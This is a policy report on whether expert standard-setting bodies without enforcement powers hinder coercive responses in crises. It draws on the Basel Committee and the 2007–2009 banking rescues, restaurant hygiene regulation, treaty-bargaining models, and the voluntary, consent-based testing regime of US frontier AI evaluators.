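# Expert standard-setting bodies without enforcement powers, and what happens when a crisis comes

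## What these bodies do, what they cannot do, and the claim about crises

One claim about institutional design is that governments agree more readily to create an expert body if it has no power to compel anyone. The drawback, on this view, is that when somebody refuses to cooperate in a later crisis, the body that understands the problem best cannot force them to.

Most of the bodies in this report are standard-setting bodies, which write technical rules, tests or recommendations for others to follow. A typical example is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which central bank governors from the G10, a group of rich countries, set up in 1974. Its members are now forty-five central banks and supervisory authorities from twenty-eight jurisdictions, and they agree on standards such as how much capital banks should hold. Its charter gives its decisions no legal force, yet *The Basel Committee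 on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* (2023) describes it as the most important international standard-setter in financial regulation. Comparable bodies write standards for securities markets, insurance and company accounts, and the World Health Organization issues recommendations when a disease spreads across borders. More recently, governments have founded evaluators of artificial intelligence. An evaluator tests a product or checks conduct and reports what it finds.

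### Four functions

The Basel chapter divides the work of any regulatory regime into setting standards, monitoring conduct and enforcement. Enforcement covers two functions that different people often perform, judging whether someone has broken a rule and sanctioning them if they have, which makes four functions in all.

Federal, state and local bodies share the work of regulating restaurant hygiene in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency, publishes the Food Code, a model that state and local regulators use when they write their own food safety rules. The preface to the 2005 edition describes the code as "neither federal law nor federal regulation", and publishing it gives the agency no power over restaurants.

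Restaurants in New York City must follow the city's Health Code and state law. Inspectors from the city's Health Department give points for violations under New York City's *Food Service Establishment Inspection Procedures*. Undercooked poultry, for example, adds 10 or 28 points. A restaurant with fewer than 14 points gets an "A" to display by its entrance. One with 14 or more gets a second inspection, and then a "B" or a "C" if it still has 14 or more. An owner can dispute the inspector's findings before the Health Tribunal, which is part of the city's Office of Administrative Trials and Hearings (OATH). NYC Business' *Settle a Food Service Establishment Violation* stresses that OATH is separate from the Health Department. The department ran the tribunal itself until July 2011.

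Two bodies share the power to impose sanctions. A hearing examiner who upholds a violation must impose the penalty set by a published schedule. According to OATH, penalties usually range from $200 to $2,000, and are higher for repeat offenders. The Health Department can order the restaurant closed, and must inspect it again before letting the owner reopen.

A body that cannot enforce its rules may still check whether its members follow them. The Basel Committee sets standards, monitors their adoption and judges compliance, but it has no power of enforcement. Since 2012 its members have assessed one another's banking rules and given them published grades, from "compliant" down to "non-compliant".

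### Expertise, insulation and enforcement power

Expertise, insulation and enforcement power are separate properties, although people often speak of "independent expert bodies" as if the three always came together. A body has expertise when its staff understand the subject. It has insulation when appointment rules, funding or procedure protect it from day-to-day direction by politicians. It has enforcement power when the law lets it compel access or conduct, block an activity or impose a penalty.

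A central bank normally has all of these. Quaglia (2022), in *The non-reversal of delegation in international standard-setting in finance*, places central banks among what political scientists call non-majoritarian institutions. Voters do not elect them, governments have given them authority over some field, and politicians can override their decisions only under conditions set by law. Handing over a task in this way is called delegation, with the governments or legislatures as principals and the body as their agent. Principals delegate to get better decisions on technical questions, to make their promises more credible, and to have someone else to blame for unpopular decisions, among other reasons. The European Central Bank, for example, supervises banks in the euro area, and the EU treaties forbid it to take instructions from governments. Quaglia notes, however, that some countries have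 taken powers back from their central banks and other domestic financial authorities.

An advisory committee may have no power beyond its expertise. In 2026 President Donald Trump commissioned a report on the risks of AI from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The president chooses the council's members and can ignore its advice.

The US government's AI evaluator is in a similar position. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, the centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It lost one director within days of his appointment and the next after a few months. Two unnamed former officials said the centre had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could alter or mute its findings. Others think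 that closeness to the president might bring it the prominence and money that insulated bodies can lack.

These differences matter because the claim is only about enforcement power. When a poorly funded and politically exposed body does badly in a crisis, the cause may be its budget or its director's fear of dismissal, and legal powers would not have fixed either.

### Soft law

Soft law means written rules that people are meant to follow but that are not legally binding. The term has always made lawyers uneasy, and some deny that such rules are law at all. In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) treat it as a spectrum between binding treaties and mere political positions. They define it as non-binding rules that either shape how states understand their binding obligations or contain promises that create expectations about future conduct.

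Their borderline case is SALT II, a treaty on strategic arms that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979. The Senate never ratified it, and in 1982 the Reagan administration announced that it would not seek ratification. Reagan nonetheless said the United States would abide by the terms as long as the Soviet Union did, and both governments complied for several years. This arrangement could be called soft law or a political commitment.

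Other writers use "soft law" for rules so vague that almost any conduct complies with them. Vagueness is separate from lack of binding force, since a non-binding standard can be exact and a binding treaty can be very vague. Guzman and Meyer also offer several explanations of why states choose soft law, including that the parties lose less when it is breached.

A non-binding rule can still take effect, most directly when a legislature or regulator copies it into its own law, which inspectors and courts then enforce. Members of the Basel Committee expect one another to do this with the standards they have agreed. The FDA's Food Code gives an idea of how well this works when nobody can require adoption. By the FDA's count, at the end of 2025 agencies in 37 states with about two thirds of the US population had adopted one of the three most recent editions counted. Only 14 states, with about a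 quarter of the population, had the newest of these, from 2022. One agency had kept the 1995 edition throughout the ten years the count covers, and two had never adopted any edition. The FDA has since issued a 2026 edition. If this pattern is typical, adoption is broad but takes years, so it helps in an emergency mainly where a government has already written the rule into law.

The other routes do not need a legislature. The Basel chapter lists the costs that a country risks when its peers publish a poor grade:

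- Its officials lose credibility, and with it bargaining strength, in later negotiations.
- Investors may read the departure from the standard as a sign of a weak banking system.
- Foreign supervisors may place extra legal requirements on the country's banks, either because they consider them riskier or in retaliation.

In the last of these cases, a foreign supervisor does use legal power, but the Committee has no control over that power.

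Scholars disagree about how much such pressure achieves. *Soft Law and the Global Financial System* argues that reputation, markets and institutions make international financial law more coercive than classical theories predict. The Basel chapter gives more reason for doubt. A country that departs from a Basel standard faces no strictly legal consequences, so domestic interests prevail more easily when the time comes to apply it. Many academics and regulators saw this as the Committee's greatest institutional failing before the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

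Restaurants offer some evidence for caution about relying on reputation. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Leslie and Jin (2003), in *The Effects of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital cases of foodborne illness fell by 20 percent. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used more hospital records and new data on reported illnesses, and concluded that the fall in hospital cases does not hold up. Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, defended the result but conceded that the decline is statistically insignificant when compared with the rest of Southern California. That is arguably the better comparison, since an outbreak can hit a whole region at once.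 Publicity may well have changed how restaurants behaved in front of inspectors, but it is much less clear that it made diners healthier. Los Angeles also had inspectors with access to the kitchens, which a body that relies on reputation alone may not have.

### What counts as coercion in a crisis

A crisis here is an event that threatens serious harm and leaves less time than ordinary rule-making takes. The response is everything that public bodies do about it, during the event or afterwards. An action is coercive if an authority imposes an order, ban, seizure, sanction or penalty on an unwilling party, and most of the response is not coercive. If a restaurant's customers fall ill, for example, officials may advise diners which symptoms to watch for, pay for laboratory tests, or coordinate with the neighbouring county by comparing cases. Closing the kitchen against the owner's will would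 be coercive.

Some cases are borderline. An owner who closes for a week to avoid bad publicity has yielded to pressure, but no authority has coerced him. If he closes because an inspector has threatened an order, the inspector's legal power caused the closure, even without a written order. Such threats count as evidence that enforcement power matters, provided the inspector has the power to carry them out.

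The definition also keeps the claim from being true simply because a body without enforcement power cannot coerce anyone. The interesting possibility is that the body's design makes it harder for anyone else to use coercion, for instance because national authorities wait for its verdict, or because governments that have founded a weak body see no need to give strong powers to another. If a ministry or a national supervisor can step in at once, the missing power may do no harm.

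### Why AI evaluators belong in the comparison

AI evaluators do more testing than rule-making. The US evaluator opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It mainly does pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its release. It concentrates on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, an announcement by its parent institute, NIST. Developers frequently give it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed so that it can examine dangerous capabilities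 thoroughly.

All of this depends on the developers' consent. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in the same month that all five major American developers were taking part voluntarily, and that the centre had no permanent basis in law. NIST describes "voluntary product improvements" as an outcome of the agreements. The centre also does some standard-setting. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, mentions an initiative on standards for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. The federal road safety agency goes much further with cars. According to ABC News, it crashes them into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national safety standards.

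So the evaluators share the feature that the claim is about, because a government has assembled experts on a danger without giving them power to act on what they learn. In one respect they are worse placed than the standard-setters in finance, since Basel Committee members also work for authorities that can give orders to banks, while an evaluator's staff have no second post with legal powers. An evaluator also needs access to a particular model at a particular moment, and if the developer refuses, it may have nothing to report. If the tests do reveal a danger, no action follows until the developer holds the model back or another authority intervenes.

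### Five questions for every case

The cases differ a great deal in subject and scale, so the same questions have to be put to each of them.

1. What power did the founders leave out, and is there evidence that leaving it out eased agreement? A weak body is not evidence by itself, because its founders may never have wanted a strong one. A rejected draft with stronger powers would be better evidence, as would a negotiator's account of a party that refused to join until the powers were gone.

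2. What did the body do in the crisis? It may have given advice, changed its own standards, coordinated others or stayed silent. A warning that nobody heeded counts as something it did.

3. Who used coercion, under which law, and how fast? The answer is often a national authority acting under a statute older than the crisis. Speed has to be judged against the crisis: a month is quick for a banking reform and very slow for an epidemic.

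4. Did the design delay, weaken or prevent coercion? This is the hardest of the five, since it calls for a guess at what a stronger body would have done, and at whether governments would have founded a stronger body at all. Where national authorities had the power and hesitated for reasons of their own, the founding agreement is not to blame. The claim is on firmest ground where nobody had the power, or where those who had it held back because of the body's position.

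5. What changed afterwards? Governments may grant new powers, found another body, tighten monitoring or leave things as they were. New powers suggest that governments had come to see the gap as a real one, although after a public failure they also have reason to look busy. Leaving the body weak is just as ambiguous: they may have found that its weakness did no harm, or they may still have been unable to agree on anything stronger.

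## Why leaving out enforcement can ease agreement, and what it may cost later

Leaving out enforcement may make it easier to agree on founding a body, and it may cause problems later in a crisis, but either could be true without the other. Most of the theory deals with the founding and comes from the study of treaties between states.

### Two states and two deals

Political scientists have often treated cooperation between states as a repeated prisoners' dilemma. In this game both players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain for a while by cheating. If they expect to keep dealing with each other, the threat of retaliation can deter both from cheating. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that states must first settle on an agreement, and that they usually want different ones. He therefore modeled cooperation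 in two stages, bargaining and then enforcement.

The bargaining stage is a war of attrition. Two deals are on offer, x and y. State 1 prefers x and state 2 prefers y, but both prefer either deal to none. In a trade negotiation, for example, x might require state 2 to open its market to one of state 1's products, while y is the same treaty without that concession. Each state holds out, hoping the other will concede, and meanwhile both go without the benefits of cooperation. Once one concedes, they play the repeated prisoners' dilemma under the deal the other wanted.

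The model needs only a few quantities. The numbers in the last column belong to an invented example, with time in years.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | the two available deals, with x larger than y | 0.7 and 0.3 |
| z | the deal in force, which gives state 1 a benefit of z a year and state 2 a benefit of 1 − z | 0.7 or 0.3 |
| c1, c2 | what each state loses per year without cooperation | 0.2 each |
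| a | what a state gains per year by cheating while the other complies | 1.2 |
| Δ | the detection lag, or how long a state can cheat before the other notices and responds | varies |
| r | the discount rate, which is low if states care a lot about the future | 0.10 or 0.05 |

Fearon assumes the harshest form of retaliation: once either state has noticed the other cheating, both stop cooperating for good. If state 1 keeps to the deal, it earns z every year, which is worth z/r today. If it cheats, it earns the larger amount a until state 2 responds, and loses c1 every year after that. The value of cheating today is then (1/r)[a(1 − e^(−rΔ)) − c1·e^(−rΔ)]. State 1 complies if z/r is at least as large as this. Making the same comparison for state 2, whose share is 1 − z, gives the condition for an enforceable deal:

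r·Δ ≤ min{ ln[(a + c1)/(a − z)], ln[(a + c2)/(a − 1 + z)] }

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula uses min, the smaller of the two values, because the deal collapses as soon as either state would rather cheat. A deal is easier to enforce if the states care about the future, spot cheating early, gain little from it and suffer badly when cooperation ends.

In the example, each deal gives one state 0.7 and the other 0.3, and the state with 0.3 has more reason to cheat. For that state the logarithm is ln(1.4/0.9), or about 0.44, so at a discount rate of 0.10 both deals are enforceable if cheating is detected within about 4.4 years. An even split would be enforceable with a lag of up to 6.9 years, because neither state would get as little as 0.3.

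The same quantities determine how long the bargaining takes. If the states do not settle at once, the expected time until one of them concedes is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)])

The wait comes to 4 years at a discount rate of 0.10 and 8 years at 0.05. A side that holds out successfully gains the difference between the two deals over all the years to come, (x − y)/r, and halving the discount rate doubles that gain. So greater patience, which makes a deal easier to keep, also delays agreement. The wait is shorter if going without agreement hurts more: with c1 and c2 at 1 instead of 0.2, it would fall from 4 years to about a year and a half.

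### What an unenforceable deal is worth

Suppose now that cheating takes six years to detect and the discount rate is 0.10. Neither deal is enforceable, both states expect to cheat, and it hardly matters which text they sign. Either state loses nothing by accepting the other's preferred deal, because it doesn't intend to keep it. This is the core of the argument that weak enforcement makes agreement easier.

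But states may not agree quickly, because a state that expects no benefit from a deal can hold out indefinitely without losing anything. Where states cannot monitor or enforce an agreement, Fearon expects them to discuss how to make monitoring feasible, make vague commitments that serve some political purpose, sign framework agreements that organise later talks, or not bargain at all.

A body that only monitors can change this without punishing anyone. If it cut the detection lag from six years to one, both deals in the example would become enforceable, because the states would punish violations themselves by ending their cooperation. In actual arms control talks, the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections in the 1950s, and according to Fearon, the bargaining that did take place then was not serious, especially on the American side. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was feasible because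 each side could easily tell whether the other had resumed tests in the atmosphere. Reconnaissance satellites then made it possible to bargain over missiles in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Dai, another political scientist, notes that researchers have long seen the main contribution of international institutions as supplying information about compliance, on which reciprocity and reputation depend.

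But once the parties can expect a deal to last, their choice of deal matters again, and the four-year wait in the example returns. In SALT I the hard questions were which missiles to count and how many each side could have. Fearon concludes that the "stronger" states expect a set of international rules to be, the harder they may find it to agree on them. Rules are strong in this sense if states expect them to last and bind, whoever enforces them. A body's lack of legal powers should therefore ease bargaining only if nobody else will hold the parties to the deal either. If the members of a standard-setter expect one another to write its standards into national law, they have good reason to fight over the text, even though the standard-setter cannot enforce it.

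The model is limited to two states and two possible deals. If the states could instead divide the gains as they liked, bargaining theory typically predicts that they would agree at once when they know each other's interests, but it offers no clear prediction when they have private information. In a larger group, a state that holds out also risks seeing the others go ahead without it, as France and Germany threatened to do when talks with Britain over the Single European Act stalled in the 1980s. That risk discourages delay, but Fearon leaves open whether it outweighs the incentive to hold out.

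Fearon also offered cases instead of a systematic test, and the most persuasive come from trade. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, the key concessions came only just before the American negotiators' authority expired. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass three times while each waited for the other to back down on farm subsidies. Fearon attributes this to both sides expecting the result to bind them.

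### Depth, and the punishment it needs

Agreements with weak enforcement can be easier to reach, but Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that such agreements also require less of their parties than those with strong enforcement. Downs and his colleagues define an agreement's depth as how far it makes states change their behaviour, compared with what they would have done without it. A treaty that commits a government to tariffs it had already decided on has no depth.

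In one model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 percent if they did not cooperate. The deeper the tariff cut they agree on, the more both gain if they keep to it, but the gain from cheating grows faster, so deterring it takes a longer punishment. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if a cheat faces two periods of retaliation. Even if retaliation never ended, the countries could not sustain a cut deeper than 37.19 percent. The exact figures depend on the functions in the model, but more generally, deep agreements need heavy punishment when cheating pays, and some would not hold under any punishment.

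Downs and his co-authors were arguing against what they call the managerial school, which is much more hopeful about bodies without enforcement powers. It holds that states seldom break agreements on purpose. They do so because the wording is ambiguous, because they lack the means to do what they promised, or because social and economic conditions change in ways they cannot control. The school also argues that punishment does not address these causes, is expensive, can set off a long series of counter-retaliations, and works mainly against weak countries, since only the major powers can impose sanctions on their own. It recommends better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and above all transparency, which also deters deliberate cheating because states expect to gain less from it if they think they will be found out.

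Chayes and Chayes (1993), the school's best-known members, argued in *On compliance* that no empirical procedure could verify the general level of compliance. They treated "nations generally comply" and "nations cheat whenever it suits them" as competing assumptions. Critics nonetheless often present good compliance as the school's central finding.

If the managerial school is right, a body without enforcement power can do nearly everything worth doing. Its account is most convincing for governments that are willing to comply but confused or short of money. A crisis that calls for coercion involves deliberate refusal, which the school regards as the exception.

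Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally good, but they doubt that it proves much, because states may comply without enforcement when a treaty requires little of them. They find many such treaties. The SALT I interim agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers at its existing level. The Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer, according to research they cite, mostly codified cuts that polluters were prepared to make anyway. Governments reached consensus on the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement to clean up the sea, by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution kept rising. This last case is close to the bargain in the claim, in which governments agree because the agreement will not bind them.

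From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount. The body in charge, now called the International Maritime Organization, then required separate ballast tanks, which made compliance much easier to check. States could detain in port a tanker that lacked the right certificate, and a single day's detention cost its operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. Compliance with the equipment rule became almost perfect. Because better monitoring and heavier penalties arrived together, their effects cannot be separated in this case. But it does show that an international body can write a demanding standard while states do the detaining.

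The treaties that cut nuclear and conventional forces in Europe in the late Cold War and after are counterexamples, because they were deep but had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues concede this, but suggest that the collapse of the Soviet system explains much of the depth. Counting formal provisions may also be misleading. Dai points to evidence from Downs and colleagues that fear of punishment helped keep the superpowers to some arms agreements without such provisions. Fearon raises a more serious objection, that if fear of cheating were keeping states from much better agreements, their leaders should be unhappy about it and looking for better enforcement. He notes that Downs and colleagues did not show that American and Soviet leaders felt this way.

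In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) reports on 50 multilateral environmental agreements signed by the United States, which he had examined with two colleagues. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten named a specific sanction, fine or other procedure. There was a high correlation (0.74) between an agreement's depth and its level of enforcement. But the researchers measured depth by how much behaviour had changed since the signing, which includes changes that would have happened without the agreement. Governments that were already determined to act may also have been the ones willing to accept penalties. Downs calls the measure crude and the data a small first step.

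### Whether enforcement puts governments off

The argument so far rests on the assumption that the prospect of enforcement makes governments hesitate. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2015), in *How The Prospect of Non-Compliance Affects Elite Preferences for International Cooperation*, tested part of this assumption on 95 Americans who might make such decisions. They included former members of Congress, trade negotiators, senior officials, business executives and staff of non-governmental organisations, and averaged 22 years of relevant experience.

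Each subject read about a proposed trade agreement. Some, chosen at random, read that an independent mechanism would promptly take away some of the treaty's benefits from any country that broke the rules. The others read that the treaty had no formal way to punish violations. The subjects said how likely they would be to join, choosing one of five bands from 0–20 percent to 81–100 percent. They then learned that their own country had a 50 percent chance of being unable to comply, and answered again.

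After the news, the share of subjects who put their chance of joining above 60 percent fell from 64 percent to 37 percent, and the average estimate fell by about 15 percentage points. The average fall was only about 3 points larger among those whose treaty had an enforcement mechanism, and this difference was not statistically significant. Patience mattered more than enforcement. Subjects who were more willing to wait for a larger cash prize in a separate task became more reluctant to join than impatient ones did. The researchers conclude that leaders dislike making promises they may break, whether or not a treaty punishes them for it, possibly because they worry about reputation or later retaliation.

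This counts against the simple version of the claim, that removing penalties removes reluctance, but the test is too weak to rule it out. With 95 subjects, the estimate is so imprecise that enforcement could have added around 12 points to the fall, nearly as much as the average fall itself. The researchers also reminded all the subjects that a default could damage their country's credibility, which may have made the two treaties seem more alike. The subjects could only accept or reject a ready-made treaty on trade, a field where they were used to enforcement. They could not bargain the powers away, as founders do.

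Enforcement can even attract members, because a government that fears cheating by others more than its own temptation to cheat will want a stronger body. Hafner-Burton and colleagues report from related work that, before any mention of default, subjects were more willing to join the treaty that had an enforcement mechanism. Each country gained more from the treaty if others also complied, so a penalty that bound the others was an advantage. The Uruguay Round, which created the World Trade Organization (WTO), made retaliation against violators almost automatic, and Downs reads the negotiating history as showing that there would have been no agreement without those provisions.

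Some scholars nevertheless recommend starting soft. They argue that an agreement should include nearly every state, ask little at first, decide by near-unanimity and avoid coercion, because taking part will gradually change what governments want. Downs compared 14 environmental agreements of this kind with 7 that began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement. The typical strong-start agreement was about 53 percent deeper on his scale, and nearly a third of the soft-start agreements seemed to have achieved nothing. The strong-start group also increased its membership by 308 percent on average, partly because it started small. With only 21 agreements, the comparison is suggestive at best. It fits the idea that a soft start brings in more parties at first, but casts doubt on the hope that they will later agree to more.

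### How the design could get in the way of coercion

None of this research examines a body without enforcement powers during a crisis. The design of such a body could delay or weaken coercion in at least five ways, but each is open to a serious objection.

The most obvious drawback of leaving out enforcement is that nobody may have the legal power to act when a crisis comes. An inspector can close a restaurant within hours because legislators wrote the law long before anyone fell ill. Without such a law, a government has to stretch an old one, pass a new one or rely on persuasion. However, somebody else may hold the power, as the tanker case shows. Pressure may also come through markets, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards on money laundering, has learned to use it.

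A body may also depend on goodwill that punishment would destroy. If a company lets evaluators in by choice, and a ministry then uses their findings to ban its product, the company may not let them in again, and other companies may refuse too. Evaluators who see this coming have a reason to write mild reports. The managerial school would say that people tell more to a colleague than to a policeman, so a body with powers might gain access but learn less. The Soviet Union kept inspectors out because it expected the United States to use them as spies. When an American envoy denied this, Khrushchev answered, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." Outsiders can sometimes find things out without permission, as the superpowers did with satellites.

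Weak standards could be a problem too. If the founders agreed only on what everyone was already doing, an authority that wants to act in the crisis has no demanding rule to apply and must first work out what to demand. But Fearon's model suggests that standards without enforcement need not be weak, because a state that expects no enforcement can sign a strict text as easily as a lax one. Eleven international fisheries commissions, for example, issued ambitious rules with weak enforcement, and their members regularly broke them. The rules did little to protect fish, but a government that wanted to act could have copied them into law.

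Changing the body's mandate may need the consent of every member, including those that insisted on a weak one. Downs argues that near-unanimity rules tie an organisation to the members slowest to change their minds, and Quaglia makes a similar point about international bodies with many principals. In a crisis that lasts for weeks, a new mandate could come too late. Governments that agree can instead found a new body or act together outside the old one, as the states that wanted a strict ban on land mines did in 1997, when several major military powers would not join.

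Finally, the body's existence may make stronger law look unnecessary. A minister who is asked what the government is doing about the danger can point to a committee of experts, and opponents of regulation can argue that the experts should have time to finish their work. This effect is plausible but hard to prove, because it requires showing that a law would have passed if the body hadn't existed. A weak body can also have the opposite effect, by documenting the problem and making it embarrassing to do nothing. The tanker regime is consistent with both effects, since its early failure led to a much stronger rule, but only after 24 years.

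### Reluctance before the body existed

All five mechanisms apply only if someone wanted to use coercion and the design prevented it. But governments that refused to be bound when they founded the body may be just as unwilling to coerce anyone in a crisis. That reluctance would then explain both the weak body and the weak response, and the design itself would have had very little effect.

In Downs's account, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which preceded the WTO, had weak penalties because politicians expected that they would sometimes want to break its rules. They believed that free trade would usually benefit them, but they also knew that in a severe recession industries threatened by imports would demand protection, and that refusing would do them serious political harm. They could not say in advance exactly when this would happen, and they feared that other countries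 would abuse an escape clause. So they chose penalties high enough to discourage frequent violations but low enough to let them break the rules when the pressure became intense. They would not have agreed to heavier penalties, even though these might well have restrained them in a recession.

Governments can also fail to act when nothing in an agreement prevents them. After the First World War, the Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of warships. According to a historian cited by Downs and colleagues, the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics inhibited its response to the violations it knew about or suspected. Better monitoring would have helped with the undetected violations, but it would not have removed the political obstacles to acting on the others.

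Comparing many weak bodies with many strong ones cannot easily show the effect of leaving out enforcement, because governments choose each body's design to suit their own intentions, so Hafner-Burton and colleagues used an experiment. Case studies have to rely on whether an authority left a power unused or tried to act and found that it had no power to do so. A change of government between the founding and the crisis is especially informative, because the reluctant politicians have gone but the limits they wrote into the founding agreement remain.

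Within a single country, by contrast, the reluctant parties are mostly firms, which cannot veto a law. They can lobby, go to court or threaten to move abroad, but a legislature can give an existing body new powers by an ordinary vote without their consent. The prospect of such a vote can also affect voluntary agreements. In Fearon's terms, a firm that expects a strict law if talks fail has a high cost of going without agreement, so it should give way sooner. A firm that expects no law can hold out, or offer only what it already planned to do.

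A domestic body is therefore easier to strengthen than an international one. If a legislature leaves a domestic body weak for years after a danger has become plain, the founding agreement is a poor excuse. Legislators probably did not want a stronger body, or could not find a majority for one. The original design may still matter in a fast crisis, because even a willing legislature can take months to pass a law, while an official who already has the power can sign an order the same day.

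## The Basel Committee and the banking crises of 2008 and 2023

The Basel Committee grew out of the bank failures of 1974. That June, German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt in Cologne while markets in New York were still open. Other banks had already paid Herstatt in German marks and were waiting for dollars in return. Fromage (2021), in *The (multilevel) articulation of the European participation in international financial fora*, traces the Committee to crises of this kind, which showed that countries could no longer regulate banks in isolation once the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates had ended.

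The Basel Committee's founding is weak evidence that leaving out enforcement makes agreement easier. The central bank governors created it without a treaty, but they had no authority to sign one. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that national regulators cannot enter into treaties with other countries. A treaty would have needed the approval of their governments, and usually of their parliaments. That would surely have taken longer, but no government seems to have proposed a treaty, so there is no rejected draft to compare with the committee.

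They did have a reason to want common rules. Quaglia describes a dilemma that earlier scholars had identified. Strict rules make a country's banks safer but raise their costs, so if a country tightens its rules alone, its banks lose business to foreign banks. The country also remains exposed to failures abroad, because banking crises spread across borders.

### Capital ratios and the accord of 1988

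The Committee's best-known rules concern capital, the part of a bank's funding that it does not have to repay, which is mainly shareholders' money and profits the bank has kept. When borrowers default, the loss comes out of capital first, so depositors lose nothing until the capital is gone. A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its assets, with each asset weighted for risk. The table shows an invented bank and uses the 1988 accord's weights for these assets, assuming that the governments and banks concerned are in rich countries.

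| Asset | Amount ($ million) | Risk weight | Weighted amount ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to other banks | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Home mortgages | 300 | 50% | 150 |
| Loans to businesses | 400 | 100% | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 570 |

This bank has borrowed $950 million from depositors and others, and has $50 million of capital. Its ratio of capital to weighted assets is 50/570, or 8.8 percent. The accord's minimum was 8 percent, or $45.6 million for this bank. If the bank has to write off $10 million of business loans, its capital falls to $40 million, its weighted assets fall to $560 million and its ratio falls to 7.1 percent. It must then raise new capital or shrink. A loss of $50 million, only 5 percent of its assets, would wipe out its capital.

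Central bankers had discussed common capital rules for years before they agreed on any. In 1982 Mexico announced that it could not service its debts, and other Latin American countries followed. The crisis showed how little capital the large American banks had to absorb the losses. In 1983 Congress passed the International Lending Supervision Act, which required regulators to set minimum capital levels and to encourage other countries to do the same. American banks complained that they would lose business to Japanese rivals with much less capital.

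American regulators and the Bank of England announced in January 1987, while talks in the Committee were moving slowly, that they had agreed on their own capital standard. Large international banks needed to operate in New York and London, and the two countries could apply their standard to any foreign bank that wanted to open or expand there. Japan reached an agreement with them later that year. The final accord let banks count part of their unrealised gains on shares as capital, a concession that mattered greatly to Japanese banks. The Committee published the accord, now known as Basel I, in July 1988 and gave banks until the end of 1992 to comply.

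The Committee's first major agreement owed much to pressure from two members with legal powers of their own. In Fearon's terms, the Anglo-American pact made failing to agree worse for everyone else. The accord's lack of legal force may still have helped, since no parliament had to ratify it. But the bargaining over Japanese shareholdings suggests that the members expected to apply what they signed.

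### Basel II and the banks' own models

Basel I gave a loan to a sound company the same weight as a loan to a struggling one. Basel II, which the Committee adopted in 2004, was meant to measure risk more finely. Under the simpler of its two approaches, the weight depended on a rating from an outside credit rating agency. A loan to a company in the top grades had a weight of 20 percent, while a loan to an unrated company kept the 100 percent weight from Basel I. Larger banks could instead use their own models if their supervisor approved. These banks estimated how likely each borrower was to default and, in the most advanced version, how much they would lose. A formula from the Committee turned the estimates into a capital requirement.

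Suppose that the invented bank's models produce weights of 25 percent for its mortgages and 60 percent for its business loans. Its weighted assets fall from $570 million to $335 million, and its minimum capital from $45.6 million to $26.8 million, although the loans are the same. If the bank reduces its capital to the new minimum, a loss of $30 million makes it insolvent, whereas it would have survived that loss under the old minimum. A bank that wants to pay higher dividends therefore has a reason to prefer optimistic estimates.

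In June 2007, Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, received permission to use its own models. In July it announced that it would raise its interim dividend by about 30 percent. In September its depositors queued to withdraw their money.

### Who acted between 2007 and 2009

The Committee could revise its guidance, but it had no money to lend. National treasuries and central banks used their powers under national law to rescue and coerce banks.

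The British government had no special procedure for taking over a failing bank when the run on Northern Rock began. The Bank of England lent it money and the Treasury guaranteed its deposits. Five months later, Parliament passed an emergency law in days and the government immediately nationalised the bank. In October 2008 the government also froze the British assets of Landsbanki, a failing Icelandic bank, under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001.

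The day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, the US Federal Reserve used a lending power from the 1930s to rescue the insurer AIG with a loan of up to $85 billion. The House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion rescue fund, but Congress approved a revised version four days later, on 3 October. Ten days after that, the Treasury secretary summoned the heads of nine large banks and told them to accept government capital. According to his prepared notes, regulators would require it of any bank that declined. The banks agreed that afternoon.

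When authorities acted slowly, it was mostly because of gaps in national law. The United States had long had a procedure for closing deposit-taking banks, but it did not cover Lehman or AIG. The United Kingdom had no such procedure for any bank. Both countries belonged to the Committee, so membership cannot explain the difference. The Committee's existence may have made governments complacent about preparing for failures, but that is guesswork.

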